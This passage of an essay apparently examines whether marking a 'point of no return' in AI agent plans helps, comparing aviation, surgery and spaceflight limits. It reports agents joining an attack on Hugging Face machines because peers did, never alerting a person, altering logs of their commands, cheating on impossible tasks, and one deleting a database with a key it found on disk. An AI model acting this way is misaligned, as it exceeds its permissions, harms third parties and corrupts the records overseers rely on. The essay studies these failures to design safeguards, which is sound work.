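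Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. One agent decided not to take part, and another continued but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

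This evidence is limited. The researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, notes that the investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The agents also had task instructions rather than an annotated plan, so nobody knows whether marked steps would have made a difference. But to an agent, an approved plan is effectively a set of instructions, and these agents disregarded theirs while acknowledging that they were doing so.

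The incident also makes logs harder to trust as a measure of progress. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those examined, agents had altered what the record showed about their commands. METR found only small, obvious tests of this. Even so, a supervisor should get the record of a deletion from the hosting company rather than from the computer the agent is working on.

Services could refuse any action that an annotated plan does not list, but this would work only for actions that go through a service able to check the plan. The PocketOS agent had found an access key stored on disk, and that key was enough to delete the database. The shop would do better to give its agent keys that work only for the approved steps, and to isolate the agent from everything else. These access controls would be needed even if every label in the plan were correct.

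Agents may also be more likely to keep to a plan with an acceptable way to fail. In Santos-Grueiro's coding tests, the instructions named an approved second place to publish, and the agents used it in eleven of twelve cases after the protected service refused the main release. By contrast, the creators of OpenAI's test tasks estimate that 30 to 40 per cent are impossible to solve in the intended way, and METR thinks that this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Some of the few that considered reporting the attack saw no way to do it. A prepared abort mode, such as declaring the task impossible and stopping, might have kept some of them within bounds, but the two situations differed in too many ways to be sure.

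AI plans meet this premise least reliably of the five. Marking a plan can help an agent that tries to follow it, but offers little protection against one that does not.

### How a mark can mislead

A wrong label can be worse than none. If an engine had failed, the crew of the 777 at Amsterdam would have been worse off following their wrong V1. If an agent writes a label from a help page and a second AI model checks it against the same page, their agreement is no evidence that the label is right. The two Amsterdam pilots also agreed, but both had used the same wrong weight. The second check should use the provider's current settings or the result of a rehearsal.

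Labels can also draw attention away from the steps they miss. Suppose a reviewer who reads every step of an unmarked plan catches 60 per cent of the dangerous ones. With a marked plan, the reviewer reads only the marked steps and catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones among them. The marks then help only if they cover more than

0.60 / 0.80 = 75 per cent

of the dangerous steps. If they cover 70 per cent, the reviewer catches 56 out of every 100 instead of 60. These numbers are invented, but the same comparison applies to any set of labels, and nobody has measured it for AI plans.

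A correct mark can also mislead, as V1 would have in the 2017 MD-83 accident if the captain had treated it as absolute. The equivalent mistake in software would be to read "point of no return" as an order to continue. If the shop has lost its old database and then finds that the new provider is charging customers twice, it can't go back, but it should still stop the charges.

### One limit or several

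V1 works as a single limit because certification covers both stopping before it and continuing the takeoff after it. Few AI plans have that property, and the original billing plan does not. Surgery and spaceflight are better models for most of that plan.

| Model | What sets the limit | If nobody speaks | Where it fits the billing plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceflight | A series of times, each closing one exit | Depends on the phase | The plan as a whole |
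| Surgery | Evidence that the next step is safe | Do not proceed | Deleting the old database |
| Takeoff | A calculated speed | Continue | The switch from one provider to the other |

Like a launch to orbit, a plan with several steps has several safe destinations, each available for a different period, and a single mark would not show these differences.

For an individual irreversible step, the surgeon's rule is the better guide. Deleting the old database can normally wait, so the agent should do it only once the reconciliation has found no discrepancies. Silence should not count as consent. In the July 2026 incident, one agent announced a high-stakes step to the others, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

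People who want to proceed tend to find the evidence sufficient, as the gap between the Strasbourg surgeons' reports and their videos suggests. Someone other than the agent waiting to delete should therefore confirm the reconciliation.

The takeoff rule suits the few minutes when the shop turns off one provider and turns on the other, because a pause then would be dangerous. Once the agent has begun the switch, it should finish unless a check fails.
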